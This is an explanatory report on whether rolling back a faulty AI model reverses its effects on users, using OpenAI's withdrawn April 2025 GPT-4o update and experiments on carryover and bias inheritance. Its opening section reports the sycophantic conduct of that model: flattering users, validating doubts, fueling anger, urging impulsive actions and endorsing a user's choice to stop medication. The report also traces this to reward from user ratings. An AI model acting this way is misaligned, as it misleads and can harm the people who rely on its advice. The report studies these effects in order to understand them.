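# Do rollbacks of an AI model's behavior undo its effects on users?

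## What a rollback restores and what it cannot reach

A rollback replaces a deployed AI model version with an earlier one because of how the newer version behaves. Like other software companies, chatbot developers restore the last acceptable version when a release goes wrong and look for the fault afterwards. This repairs the product, but people who used the faulty version may have changed what they believe, how they work or how far they trust the system, and a rollback does not directly reverse those changes.

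### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described the withdrawn version as "overly flattering or agreeable". This behavior is usually called sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user when the facts do not warrant it.

OpenAI's longer post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives the dates. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, staff could see from early usage and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before every conversation. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours to keep the service stable. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls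 back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the older version back first, with paying users due to follow later on April 29. A user's exposure means how long they dealt with the misbehaving version and how much they used it. For the general public, that period therefore lasted about five days at most, and use within it could range from one question to many hours of conversation.

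Sunday's patch caused some confusion about the source of the problem. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) compared leaked copies of the system prompt. The older text told the model to "match the user's vibe", while the replacement told it to be direct and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* (2025) quoted a post in which Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, had blamed the system message. Willison later added a correction saying OpenAI had confirmed that the "vibe" phrase was not the cause and that the new wording was a stopgap until the older model was back.

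By OpenAI's account, the model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Fortune reporter Goldman (2025) described asking for comments on an outline and being told that her material was "amazing" and "a game-changer". She enjoyed the praise until she began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) recounts that when another user asked, as a joke, about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* lists more serious reports, including a reply that endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication and an hour-long conversation in which the model came to insist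 that the user was a divine messenger. People chose which of these exchanges to post, so they don't show how often such replies occurred. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a rare kind of reply would have reached many people.

OpenAI traces the behavior to training. During reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to prompts, reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of response more likely. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. They were intended, among other things, to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified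 the shift because they sometimes favor agreeable answers. It also saw cases in which a user's saved memory made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. The company called this an early assessment. Neither post reports an experiment that removes one change at a time, so it is unknown how much each contributed.

The checks before launch mostly wrongly favored release. Standard evaluations looked good, but none of those OpenAI used to decide on deployment tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but users seemed to like it in a small A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to different groups. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to come back daily. A model that gives useless answers drives people away, but this one seems to have drawn them back, so some users may have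 formed a habit before the company recognized a fault, and that habit might outlast the rollback.

### What returns to its earlier state

A rollback is technically simple. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) covers prediction models whose data shifts over time. In its framework, the operator discards the new model, restores the stored old one and pauses retraining for a monitored period. The paper sets the default cost of a rollback at a fifth of the cost of retraining, since a rollback takes deployment work but no new training. For a chatbot, the operator keeps a file of the old model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and rolls back by directing users' requests to those weights instead of the new ones.

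An AI system's behavior depends on more than its weights. Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, defines a system's configuration as its code, data, feature definitions (the rules that turn raw data into model inputs), weights, prompt and runtime environment. Anyone who wants to reproduce past behavior has to match all six. A developer who restores old weights under a newer system prompt may therefore give users a combination they have never met. OpenAI did not specify in either post which system prompt ran with the restored GPT-4o. Besides changing the model's tone, the update adjusted when it saves memories, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for April 25.

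Outside developers who build on a provider's models may see the change, the reversal, or neither. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) distinguishes moving names such as "gpt-4o", which the provider can point at a new version without notice, from dated snapshots such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", which stay fixed. An application that calls the moving name gets both the change and the rollback, while one that calls the snapshot gets neither, so its users don't encounter the changed behavior.

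The restored version may have faults of its own. OpenAI replaced the April version of GPT-4o, which staff called HH, with the late-March version, GG. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had already written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that GG was one of them. Going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. Because GG was also sycophantic, comparing people who used HH with people who stayed on GG would measure only the effects HH added.

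OpenAI has reversed other changes for different reasons and after different lengths of time. In June 2025 it withdrew a version of o4-mini, a smaller model, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. On January 10, 2026, it mistakenly lowered the setting for how long GPT-5.2 reasons before answering, and it restored the setting on February 4. The model version did not change, but users had the lower setting for more than three weeks.

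### What stays as it was

*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a language model from the system people use, which also includes an interface and the logic that assembles prompts. The system's state includes the text on the screen and can include earlier dialogues. Old conversations, saved memories and a user's standing instructions can therefore remain in the account after a rollback and influence what the restored model writes. The paper also notes that users adapt to a model over time. A developer cannot roll back that adjustment, because it is in the user.

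The effects that remain after a rollback can take several forms. One is reliance, which means acting on a system's output, or turning to the system, instead of using one's own judgment or other people. OpenAI observed that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and someone who first did so during the April update might well continue after the rollback. Users also have a mental model of the system, an idea of what it does well, where it fails and how to ask it for things. Someone who learned during the update to add "be brutally honest" to every request may keep adding it when the restored version calls for something else.

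Trust calibration is how well a person's trust in a system matches its actual reliability. In April 2025, the reliability of OpenAI's model changed twice in under a week, and OpenAI admitted that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle. A user who found the updated version's praise convincing could trust the restored version too much, while one who found the praise absurd could trust the restored version too little and ignore good advice.

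People can also keep making an AI's systematic errors after it stops advising them, which is called bias inheritance. Someone who has read fifty inflated verdicts on business plans might start to judge plans too generously without any help. Some consequences have also already happened by the time the old version returns. If a user stopped taking medication on April 26, the rollback on April 28 did not restart it. Willison told Goldman that people might make meaningful life decisions based on advice that was only meant to make them feel good.

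Engineering measures of a rollback leave out lasting effects on users. Sadeghian and colleagues score a strategy by counting correct predictions and subtracting penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks. A wrong prediction loses one unit when it occurs and nothing later. This is a sensible way to compare maintenance strategies on streams of data, but it assumes that the damage ends when the faulty model is removed.

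### When a rollback counts as a full undo

The quantity of interest is the residual effect: the difference, after the rollback, between exposed users and what the same users would have been like without exposure. Nobody can observe the same person both ways, so a study has to estimate it from two groups:

R(t) = E[Y(t) | exposed, then restored] − E[Y(t) | never exposed]

Y is any measured behavior or belief, such as the number of personal questions a user asks per week or their confidence in a business plan. E is the average over a group, and t is the time since the rollback. Comparing the two averages gives the true effect only if the groups were alike to begin with, and random assignment is the surest way to make them so.

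A rollback fully undoes the effect on Y if R(t) is zero from the moment the old version is back. Calling the rollback complete without qualification would require the same result for every outcome that matters. No study can measure them all, so in practice the claim has to name the outcomes it covers. R(t) is also an average, so it can miss changes in individual users. If half the users come to trust the system more and the other half trust it less by the same amount, R(t) for trust is zero although everyone has changed. A severe effect on very few people also barely changes R(t).

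The comparison group is easy to leave out, and leaving it out can reverse the conclusion. Suppose that exposed users asked a chatbot 10 personal questions a week before a faulty update, 14 during it and 12 a month after the rollback. A before-and-after comparison gives 12 − 10 = 2, which looks like a lasting effect. Whether it is one depends on what similar users who never met the update were doing by then, having also started at 10:

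| Questions per week among never-exposed users, a month after the rollback | R(t) | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +2 | Exposure left people asking more |
| 12 | 0 | Usage grew for everyone, and no effect remains |
| 13 | −1 | Exposed users ask less than they otherwise would have |

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported 800 million that November. OpenAI was also changing the product. It released two new reasoning models on April 16, altered GPT-4o's instructions again on May 12 and added GPT-4.1 for paying users on May 14. Any of these changes could account for a shift in users' behavior between early April and late May.

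After a rollback, an effect may vanish at once, fade, or last until something corrects it. Suppose that R is 4 on the first day. If it halves every week, it will be 0.25 after four weeks; if nothing corrects it, it will still be 4. A developer can't distinguish these cases from a single measurement on the first day. They can wait for a fading effect to pass, but a lasting one requires further action, such as telling users which advice was wrong. Different outcomes probably last for different lengths of time. The flattering tone stops with the restored model's first reply, habits may take weeks to wear off, and a false belief can last until the person finds a reason to give it up.

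### What evidence could settle the question

Nobody appears to have published a study that follows users through a real rollback with a comparison group, so the evidence is mostly indirect. The closest design comes from companies' product experiments. Some experimenters add a post-period, when both groups get the same product again, and check whether any difference remains from the earlier treatment, which is called a carryover effect. Laboratory studies that take away an AI adviser and test people alone can detect bias inheritance, usually after brief exposure. Research on automation has long examined how trust recovers once a faulty system works again. Chat logs record how people word their requests when a model changes, but without random assignment. Randomized chatbot trials can establish how flattery or companionship affects people, and so which effects a rollback might need to undo.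 Records of actual withdrawals cover real users and the event in question, but lack a comparison group.

A better study would not require exposing people to a known fault, because many developers already release changes to a small share of traffic first (a canary release). *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends starting a new prompt on 5–10% of traffic, watching it for 24–48 hours and rolling back immediately if quality or satisfaction drops. If the developer randomly assigns users, rather than individual requests, to the new version, a failed release leaves a small group who were exposed to the fault and a large group who were not. After the rollback, both groups have the same version and the post-period can begin.

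In April 2025, OpenAI's A/B test gave the update to a small number of users first, but the general launch then exposed everyone else. Comparing the two groups after April 29 could have shown only the effect of the first group's extra days with the update.

Ideally, researchers would keep one group unexposed throughout and measure both groups before the update, during it and several times over the following months. They would count the people who stop using the product, since those people may have lost the most trust. They would also need to take some measurements away from the chatbot, asking people what they believe and have decided and giving them problems to solve alone. To separate the effects of saved context from effects that persist in the person, they could clear that context for a randomly chosen half of the exposed users, with their consent. They could also tell another random half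 that the earlier version had been unreliable, to test whether an explanation removes effects that remain after the rollback.

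## Product experiments that kept measuring after a change was switched off

For more than a decade, internet companies have run search and advertising experiments in which they kept comparing two groups of users after a change had ended. Google used these experiments to learn how people adapt to a product over months. Microsoft discovered lasting effects by accident, when users affected by one experiment distorted the results of the next.

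### The post-period design

Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain how Google's search ads group separates the direct effect of a change from what users learn while they have it. The design has four steps:

1. Divide users into two groups at random. Google usually assigns cookies, the small files that identify a browser, rather than people.
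2. Give both groups the existing product for a while. A difference at this stage points to a fault in the setup.
3. Give one group the changed product, for long enough that its behavior can adapt. Google's studies usually ran this step for about three months.
4. Give both groups the existing product again and keep measuring. This is the post-period.

In the last step both groups see the same product, so any difference between them beyond chance comes from the earlier exposure. This difference estimates the residual effect defined in the previous section.

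Running an ordinary A/B test for longer would not isolate what users have learned. Suppose a new page layout raises clicks by 5% in its first week and by 4% in its twelfth. Users may have tired of it, but the season or another update may also have changed how well the layout works. The direct effect is often much larger than the learned one, so even a small shift in the direct effect can hide what users have learned. Hohnhold and colleagues found it basically impossible to correct for such shifts with statistical models, so they changed the experiment's design.

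### Following users while they adapt

A post-period gives no results until the treatment ends. To measure learning earlier, Google runs a second experiment alongside the main one, giving the same changed product to a new random set of cookies each day. These cookies come from a large pool that otherwise gets the existing product. On day 40, the main group has had the change for 40 days, while almost everyone in the second group is new to it. Both groups are using the same product on the same date, so a difference between them reflects their earlier exposure to the change. Google calls this the cookie-day comparison.

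Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference*, write the estimate in a form equivalent to this:

δ(t) = T₀(t) − Tₜ(t)

T₀(t) is the average on day t among users who have had the change since day 0, and Tₜ(t) is the average on the same day among users who have just received it. If long-exposed users click on 8% of ads and newly exposed users on 10%, δ is −2 percentage points.

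A cookie-day comparison needs many users and changes to the experimentation system. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) reports that companies therefore reserve it for a few experiments where a team already suspects that users will adapt. The paper proposes a simpler alternative, developed at Microsoft, which subtracts the gap between the treated and control groups at the start of an experiment from the gap late in the experiment. This needs no special setup, but a seasonal shift in the direct effect can look like learning. Developers are unlikely to have set up a cookie-day comparison for a faulty AI update, because they did not expect the fault.

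### What Google's users learned about ads

Google applied these designs to "ads blindness", a decline in people's general inclination to click on ads, and to its opposite, "sightedness". Hohnhold and colleagues tracked ten changes to the number of ads and the way Google ranked them. In each case, users' willingness to click approached a new level roughly exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) attribute the direction of the shift to the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked on, including the pages those ads led to. Users who had encountered poor ads later clicked less, even when they saw the same ads as everyone else. Similarly, a chatbot user might ignore the restored version's good advice because the withdrawn version gave bad advice.

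The findings led Google to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. *Banner Ads Considered Harmful* (Gwern, 2017) quotes the Google paper's account of one of these reductions, which Google extended to another 10% of traffic each week for ten weeks. The click rate in each group jumped as soon as the ads were reduced, then kept climbing as users regained their willingness to click. A rollback of an AI model's behavior might work similarly, with some of the improvement coming immediately and the rest coming as users notice that the product is better.

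Google measured learning only for whole groups, so its averages could hide differences between users. Gwern also points out that the Google paper does not separate renewed interest in ads from changes in how many people stayed or how active they were.

### Two carryover effects at Bing

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which measures unrelated to the change being tested shifted. When the team repeated the experiment with more users, many of the effects disappeared. Bing sorted its users into fixed "buckets" and reused the buckets from one experiment to the next, so some groups already differed when a new experiment began. The team knew this could happen but was surprised by how long the differences lasted.

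In one case, researchers gave two sets of buckets of users the same product for 7 days, then ran an experiment on one set for 47 days. After switching it off, they tracked both sets for more than three weeks. They measured sessions per user, with a session ending after 30 minutes of inactivity. A difference between the sets remained after the experiment ended and disappeared about the third week after that.

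In the other case, a bug gave users what Kohavi and colleagues call "a really bad experience". Three months later, the affected buckets had still not fully returned to their earlier levels. This is the closest precedent in product research for a faulty AI update, because a company exposed people to a defect, removed it and kept counting their visits. Kohavi and colleagues do not describe the bug, so it is hard to judge which AI faults would be comparably bad.

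Some of the missing visits may have been from people who had switched to another search engine. Repairing Bing would not bring them back unless something prompted them to try it again. An analysis that covers only active users misses this loss. Simionato and colleagues at Huawei simulated a streaming service that adds advertisements and drives some users away. The lasting effect on clicks per active user was close to zero, but the total value of the users fell when those who had left were included. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* lists this survivorship bias among the main hazards of long studies, along with unstable cookies, which can make a returning person look like a new one.

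The choice of measure matters too. Kohavi and colleagues report that when a bug made Bing show very poor results, searches per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again and the ads had become relatively more useful than the results. Kohavi and colleagues therefore prefer sessions per user, reasoning that satisfied people return more often. Even that measure could mislead for a flattering chatbot, because the April 2025 GPT-4o update seems to have drawn people back, and a lasting effect might appear as extra visits.

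A carryover effect that seems to have died out may instead be too small to detect. For sessions per user, Kohavi and colleagues found that the margin of error barely shrinks as an experiment goes on, so detecting a small remaining effect requires more users rather than a longer experiment. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) similarly warns that a test for how long carryover lasts may find none because the test is weak.

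Bing's remedy was to randomly reassign users before each experiment, which spreads the affected people evenly across the new groups. This protects the next experiment but doesn't remove the effects on users. It also makes reports of no carryover harder to interpret. *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (2025) found no evidence of carryover between back-to-back experiments, but Airbnb also reassigns users each time. The result shows that the new groups were comparable, though people in both could still have been affected by the previous experiment.

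### How much a short exposure could leave behind

The exponential curves suggest a way to estimate the effect of a brief exposure. If users learn gradually, the share of the full effect they have acquired after t days is

L(t) = 1 − e^(−t/τ)

The time constant τ is the number of days it takes to get about 63% of the way to the new level. If users unlearn at the same speed, the share that remains s days after the change ends is L(t) × e^(−s/τ).

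Suppose τ is 60 days, which is only an assumption but is plausible for behavior that takes a few months to settle. The table uses this value for three lengths of exposure: 4 days, about as long as many users had the April 2025 update; the 25 days for which OpenAI mistakenly lowered GPT-5.2's reasoning setting; and the 47 days of Bing's experiment.

| Length of exposure | Share of full effect when exposure ends | 30 days later | 90 days later |
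|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 6% | 4% | 1% |
| 25 days | 34% | 21% | 8% |
| 47 days | 54% | 33% | 12% |

On this model, a fast rollback helps mainly by limiting how much users learn. Four days of exposure produce about a ninth of the effect of 47 days. Three weeks after Bing's 47-day experiment ended, the effect had roughly disappeared. The model predicts that about 70% of it would remain, so users in that experiment must have unlearned much faster than the model assumes.

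The Bing bug's effects were still noticeable after three months, but they should have vanished within weeks if they had faded as quickly as those of the 47-day experiment. With a time constant of 60 days, 22% of the initial effect would remain after three months, which would be noticeable only if the initial effect were large. So either the bug changed behavior a great deal, its effects faded slowly, or both.

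In the model, people learn a little from each encounter, as they do with ads. But one awful session may convince someone that a product is useless. The full effect would then appear on the first day, however short the exposure, and with the same 60-day constant, 61% of it would remain after a month. People in the model also keep using the restored product and gradually correct their impression, which someone who has left can't do. The 6% figure for a four-day exposure is therefore a reasonable guide to habits that form slowly, but it could badly understate the effect of a sudden bad experience.

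### Brief disruptions outside the laboratory

A strike on the London Underground in February 2014 shows that two days can be enough to change a routine. The strike closed 171 of 270 stations for some or all of 48 hours, and normal service returned on February 7. *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2015) used travel-card records to follow 18,113 regular commuters and compared those the strike had disrupted with those it hadn't.

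Of these commuters, 6,946 had made the same morning journey on all ten working days before the strike. A week after service returned, the share traveling by a different route was 1.2 to 5.4 percentage points higher among disrupted commuters, depending on how the researchers defined disruption. They prefer the 5.4-point estimate, which treats anyone who left their usual route during the strike as disrupted, because the other definitions put some disrupted people in the comparison group. But that definition also includes people who changed route for their own reasons, who may have been more willing to switch anyway. The difference is 2.6 points when only people whose usual station had closed, which they could not control, are counted as disrupted. The University of Cambridge summarized the result as about one commuter in 20.

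These commuters seem to have kept the new route because it was better. The effect was stronger where the Tube map distorts distances most, since people there were more likely to have missed a good alternative. Discovering a better route doesn't fade as an impression does, because nothing about the restored service contradicts it. However, the records end on February 15, so they can only show that the change lasted a little over a week.

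Something similar could happen when a chatbot develops a fault. A user may try a competitor, or go back to drafting their own letters, and find that they prefer it. In a study of rail strikes in Germany, Beestermöller, Jessen-Thiesen and Sandkamp conclude that temporary disruptions can make customers switch to competitors permanently. Such a change may be good for the user, but it is still a residual effect. The effect can also be concentrated in a few people. One commuter in 20 changed route completely and the rest went back to normal, but an exponential curve for the average might suggest that everyone had changed slightly.

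Habits seem to wear off more gradually. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and recorded how long they used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones. For three weeks, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour its members cut from their use. The group's daily use was 56 minutes, or 39%, lower than the control group's. It was still 19 minutes lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that.

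*Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026) expresses persistence as the fraction of an effect that remains after treatment ends. By that measure, 34% of the phone payments' effect remained in the first three weeks after they ended, and 21% in the next three. Most of the drop from 56 minutes to 19 presumably came from losing the payment, and the slower fall to 12 from the habit wearing off. If the decline continued at that pace, a rough estimate of its time constant from these two averages would be about 46 days, not far from the 60 days assumed above.

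In a 2026 policy brief, also called *Digital addiction*, the same researchers note that their volunteers were not representative of American adults. About 40% had wanted to cut their phone use by more than a fifth, which may have made the reduction easier to keep up. The researchers define habit formation as working in both directions, so a period of unusually heavy use should also raise later use. The payments tested only reductions, while a flattering chatbot that draws people in would test an increase.

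### Follow-ups of AI assistants

The studies so far measured clicks, visits, journeys and minutes, but not beliefs. A person can return to their usual number of searches and still believe something false that they read during a fault. The studies also did not test conversational products. Users can often see that search results are poor, but a chatbot can give reasons for a wrong answer and defend it when the user objects. For both reasons, an AI's effects could last longer than these experiments suggest.

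Several trials from 2025 and 2026 kept measuring after people's access to an AI had changed, though none tested withdrawing a faulty version. Some found little persistence. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 22% of participants assigned a chatbot said four weeks after the study that they had kept using it, compared with 62% of the control group who said they had kept playing their assigned word games. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) tested in three countries whether help with fact-checking left people better at telling true claims from false ones. A week later, no form of help had a significant lasting benefit across the countries. An apparent benefit among American participants came from better performance on claims they had seen before, and the control group improved on those claims too.

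Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, came closer to measuring users of a general-purpose assistant after a change had ended. They assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen, used software to block more than thirty assistants, and then let everyone return to normal use. Two weeks later, the fourteen-day group was less lonely than the one-day group by 0.16 standard deviations, a small difference, and reported spending less time with AI by 0.43 standard deviations. The usage records that some participants shared showed no significant difference in messages or time, so the lasting reduction in use may be mainly self-reported.

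Another weakness of the follow-up is that about 76% of the fourteen-day group answered it but only 66% of the one-day group, so the people who remained may no longer have been comparable. The treatment also removed a working product instead of adding a fault. Still, the trial supports the idea that two weeks of changed access can affect someone's social life after access returns to normal. Feelings of competence and autonomy did not differ significantly between the groups when the fourteen days ended, but they did at the follow-up. If that result holds up, a measurement on the day of a rollback could miss effects that appear later.

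The trial most directly relevant to faulty advice took place in a large Chinese hospital. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly offered some patients a chatbot before their appointments, in a month-long experiment covering more than 10,000 visits. The chatbot's advice leaned consistently in one direction, though it was not malfunctioning. It attached warnings to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics and 91% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time.

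Only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it, yet the offer changed the treatment of the group as a whole. The share of visits that ended with a prescription fell 4.6 percentage points from 87%, and the share that included tests rose 2.7 points from 23%. Doctors who saw these patients did not treat their other patients differently, and after the experiment they practiced the same way as doctors who had seen no patients with access.

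Chen and colleagues then followed the patients for some months. The reduction in prescriptions faded, but testing was still 1.6 points higher, about 60% of the original increase. They call this evidence suggestive, but it is the best available indication that an AI's slant can keep influencing people's decisions after the AI is gone, and that the influence can last for one decision and not for another. If they had tracked only prescriptions, they would have concluded that the chatbot's effect had ended.

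## Experiments that take the AI away and test people without it

The hospital trial in China tracked what happened to patients, but it could not show what they had learned from the chatbot. Laboratory experiments can test this more directly by taking an AI away from people who have been working with it, giving them a similar task to do alone, and comparing them with people who had worked without it. Most of these experiments are short and some use invented tasks, so they are better at showing that an effect can occur than how long it lasts.

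### Errors that outlast the adviser

The clearest evidence of bias inheritance comes from *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023). Participants played clinicians looking for a fictitious disease in images of tissue, each a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells. For half of the participants, more dark cells than light meant that the patient had the disease, and for the other half, more light cells than dark did. Everyone practiced first, and the researchers excluded the few who could not apply the rule.

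Some participants then saw a label above each image, "positive" or "negative", which the researchers presented as an AI's recommendation. The labels were wrong on every image with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones, and correct on all the others. These images needed more care than most, but people working without the AI classified about 94% of them correctly. None appeared among the first few images, so participants had time to find the AI reliable before it made its first error.

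In Experiment 2, 199 people classified 60 images with or without the labels, and then everyone classified 25 more without them. In Experiment 3, 197 people classified 40 images in each of two stages, one with the AI and one alone. Half started alone, and their first-stage results serve as the comparison. The table gives the error rates on the images that the AI always got wrong.

| | With the AI | After its removal | People who had not used the AI | Share of the effect that remained |
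|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2 | 35% | 18% | 6%, then 5% | 45% |
| Experiment 3 | 37% | 33% | 7% | 87% |

The last column shows the gap in error rates after the labels were removed as a percentage of the gap while they were there. In Experiment 2, the AI group's error rate was 29 percentage points above the comparison group's with the labels and 13 points above it afterwards, so 45% of the gap remained. In Experiment 3, the gap went from 30 points to 26, and the fall in the AI group's error rate from 37% to 33% was not statistically significant. It isn't clear why so much more of the effect remained in Experiment 3, but one possible reason is that the AI was wrong on a quarter of the images there, compared with a sixth in Experiment 2.

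Being able to do the task, or noticing that the AI made mistakes, did little to protect people from its errors. In Experiment 3, participants who started alone had an error rate of 7% on these images, which rose to 37% once the labels appeared. Asked afterwards, 80.7% of all participants in the experiment said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's recommendations. People can know that an adviser is sometimes wrong without knowing which advice is wrong. Similarly, a ChatGPT user who read in April 2025 that the new GPT-4o flattered people might still have believed what it had told them about their own business plan.

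The errors also spread to images the AI had never labeled. After removing the AI, Vicente and Matute included some images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no correct answer. In Experiment 2, people who had used the AI put 58% of these in the category that its errors favored, compared with 43% in the group that had never used it. In Experiment 3, the figures were 74% and 53%. A developer who found and corrected every wrong answer a faulty model gave might therefore still miss some of the mistakes users went on to make.

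Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. People who relied on labels may need time to go back to examining each image carefully. Or they may have learned a new rule from the AI, such as that images with slightly more light cells count as positive. Errors caused by slow readjustment should fade with practice, but those caused by a false rule might persist.

The researchers lean towards the learned-rule explanation. If people were only readjusting, their errors should have declined over the second stage of Experiment 3, but they did not decline significantly. Readjustment also doesn't easily explain the spread to ambiguous images. But the second stage had only 40 images, which may be too few to reveal a slow recovery, and in Experiment 2 errors fell by about half as soon as the AI was gone. Both explanations could be partly right.

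Participants also differed widely around these averages. In Experiment 3, the mean error rate after the AI was removed was 33%, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points. Since an error rate can't go below zero, a spread that wide means some participants copied the AI's error on most of the images while many others hardly copied it at all.

Vicente and Matute write that biased recommendations can influence behavior "in the long term", but their participants took the second part of the test immediately after the first. A case study by Kwong and colleagues suggests that something similar happens outside the laboratory. Clinicians' decisions shifted after they repeatedly saw a model's predictions, apparently because they had unintentionally learned its criteria.

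*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports several experiments, but only one of the main ones tested people after their exposure to an AI had ended. In it, 100 participants saw sets of six faces and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. Half of them then looked at pictures of financial managers made by Stable Diffusion, an image generator, 85% of which showed White men. The other half looked at abstract patterns. When everyone repeated the first task, the group that had seen the AI's pictures chose White men 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%, while the other group's rate went from 28.4% to 27.3%.

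Participants saw 100 screens for a second and a half each, or two and a half minutes in all. A six-point shift is fairly striking after so little exposure, but the second test came immediately afterwards, and the researchers say further work is needed to establish how long such effects last. Their other main experiments measured people's judgments while the AI was still in use, so they show that people learn an AI's bias but not whether they keep it once the AI is gone.

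### What a warning changes

If people inherit errors because they trust an adviser too much, a warning might prevent those errors. Vicente and Matute tested this with the same tissue task in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (2026). In Experiment 1, they told some participants that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told others that 80% were correct, and gave a third group no figure. In Experiments 2 and 3, they used a general warning that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased. Experiment 3 also included people who read the warning but never used the AI.

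| Experiment | What participants read before the task | Errors with the AI | Errors after its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | No figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 15–19% | 13–14% |
| 2 | No warning | 24–35% | 24–31% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
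| 3 | General warning, AI never used | 4% (alone) | 6% (alone) |

The ranges in Experiment 2 cover two versions of the task, one where the AI erred by missing the disease and one where it erred by finding the disease in healthy tissue. Results did not differ significantly between the versions.

In every experiment, participants who had been warned about the AI's errors did better after its removal than those who had read nothing about its accuracy, by roughly 9 to 14 points. The statistical support is weaker than this consistency suggests. In Experiment 1, the groups did not differ significantly after the AI was gone. In Experiment 2, warned participants made significantly fewer errors over the whole task. In Experiment 3, after the AI was removed, unwarned participants made significantly more errors than people who had never used it, while warned participants did not. However, the warned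 and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, and the warned group's error rate of 15% was more than twice the 6% of people who had never used the AI, so these results do not show that the warning removed the effect.

In Experiment 3, people who had read the warning copied the AI's errors about as often as unwarned people while it was advising them, but they seem to have repeated fewer of those errors once the AI was gone. Perhaps they followed the labels for convenience but were less inclined to learn from them. But in Experiments 1 and 2, warned and unwarned participants classified the ambiguous images in much the same way, so the warning did not clearly stop the bias from spreading.

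These warnings all came in advance, and none of the three experiments tested a later one. A developer who rolls back a faulty model can warn users only afterwards, when they may already have learned its errors. A general warning at that point might not do much. In Experiment 1, the participants who had read no figure estimated afterwards that 22% of the recommendations were wrong, close to the true 17%, yet they had copied more errors than anyone else. They had a fair idea of how often the AI failed, but perhaps not of which images it failed on. A notice to affected users might therefore help more if it described the kind of answer that had been wrong.

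### Effort and skill

An AI can also leave people worse at a task without teaching them anything false. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people recruited online 12 fraction problems and let a randomly chosen group use GPT-5 in a sidebar. They gave the assistant each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed the assistant without warning and gave both groups three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip any problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

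They ran this experiment twice with fractions and once with reading comprehension.

| Test after the AI's removal | Solved, after losing the AI | Solved, without ever having it | Skipped, after losing the AI | Skipped, without ever having it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, replication | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

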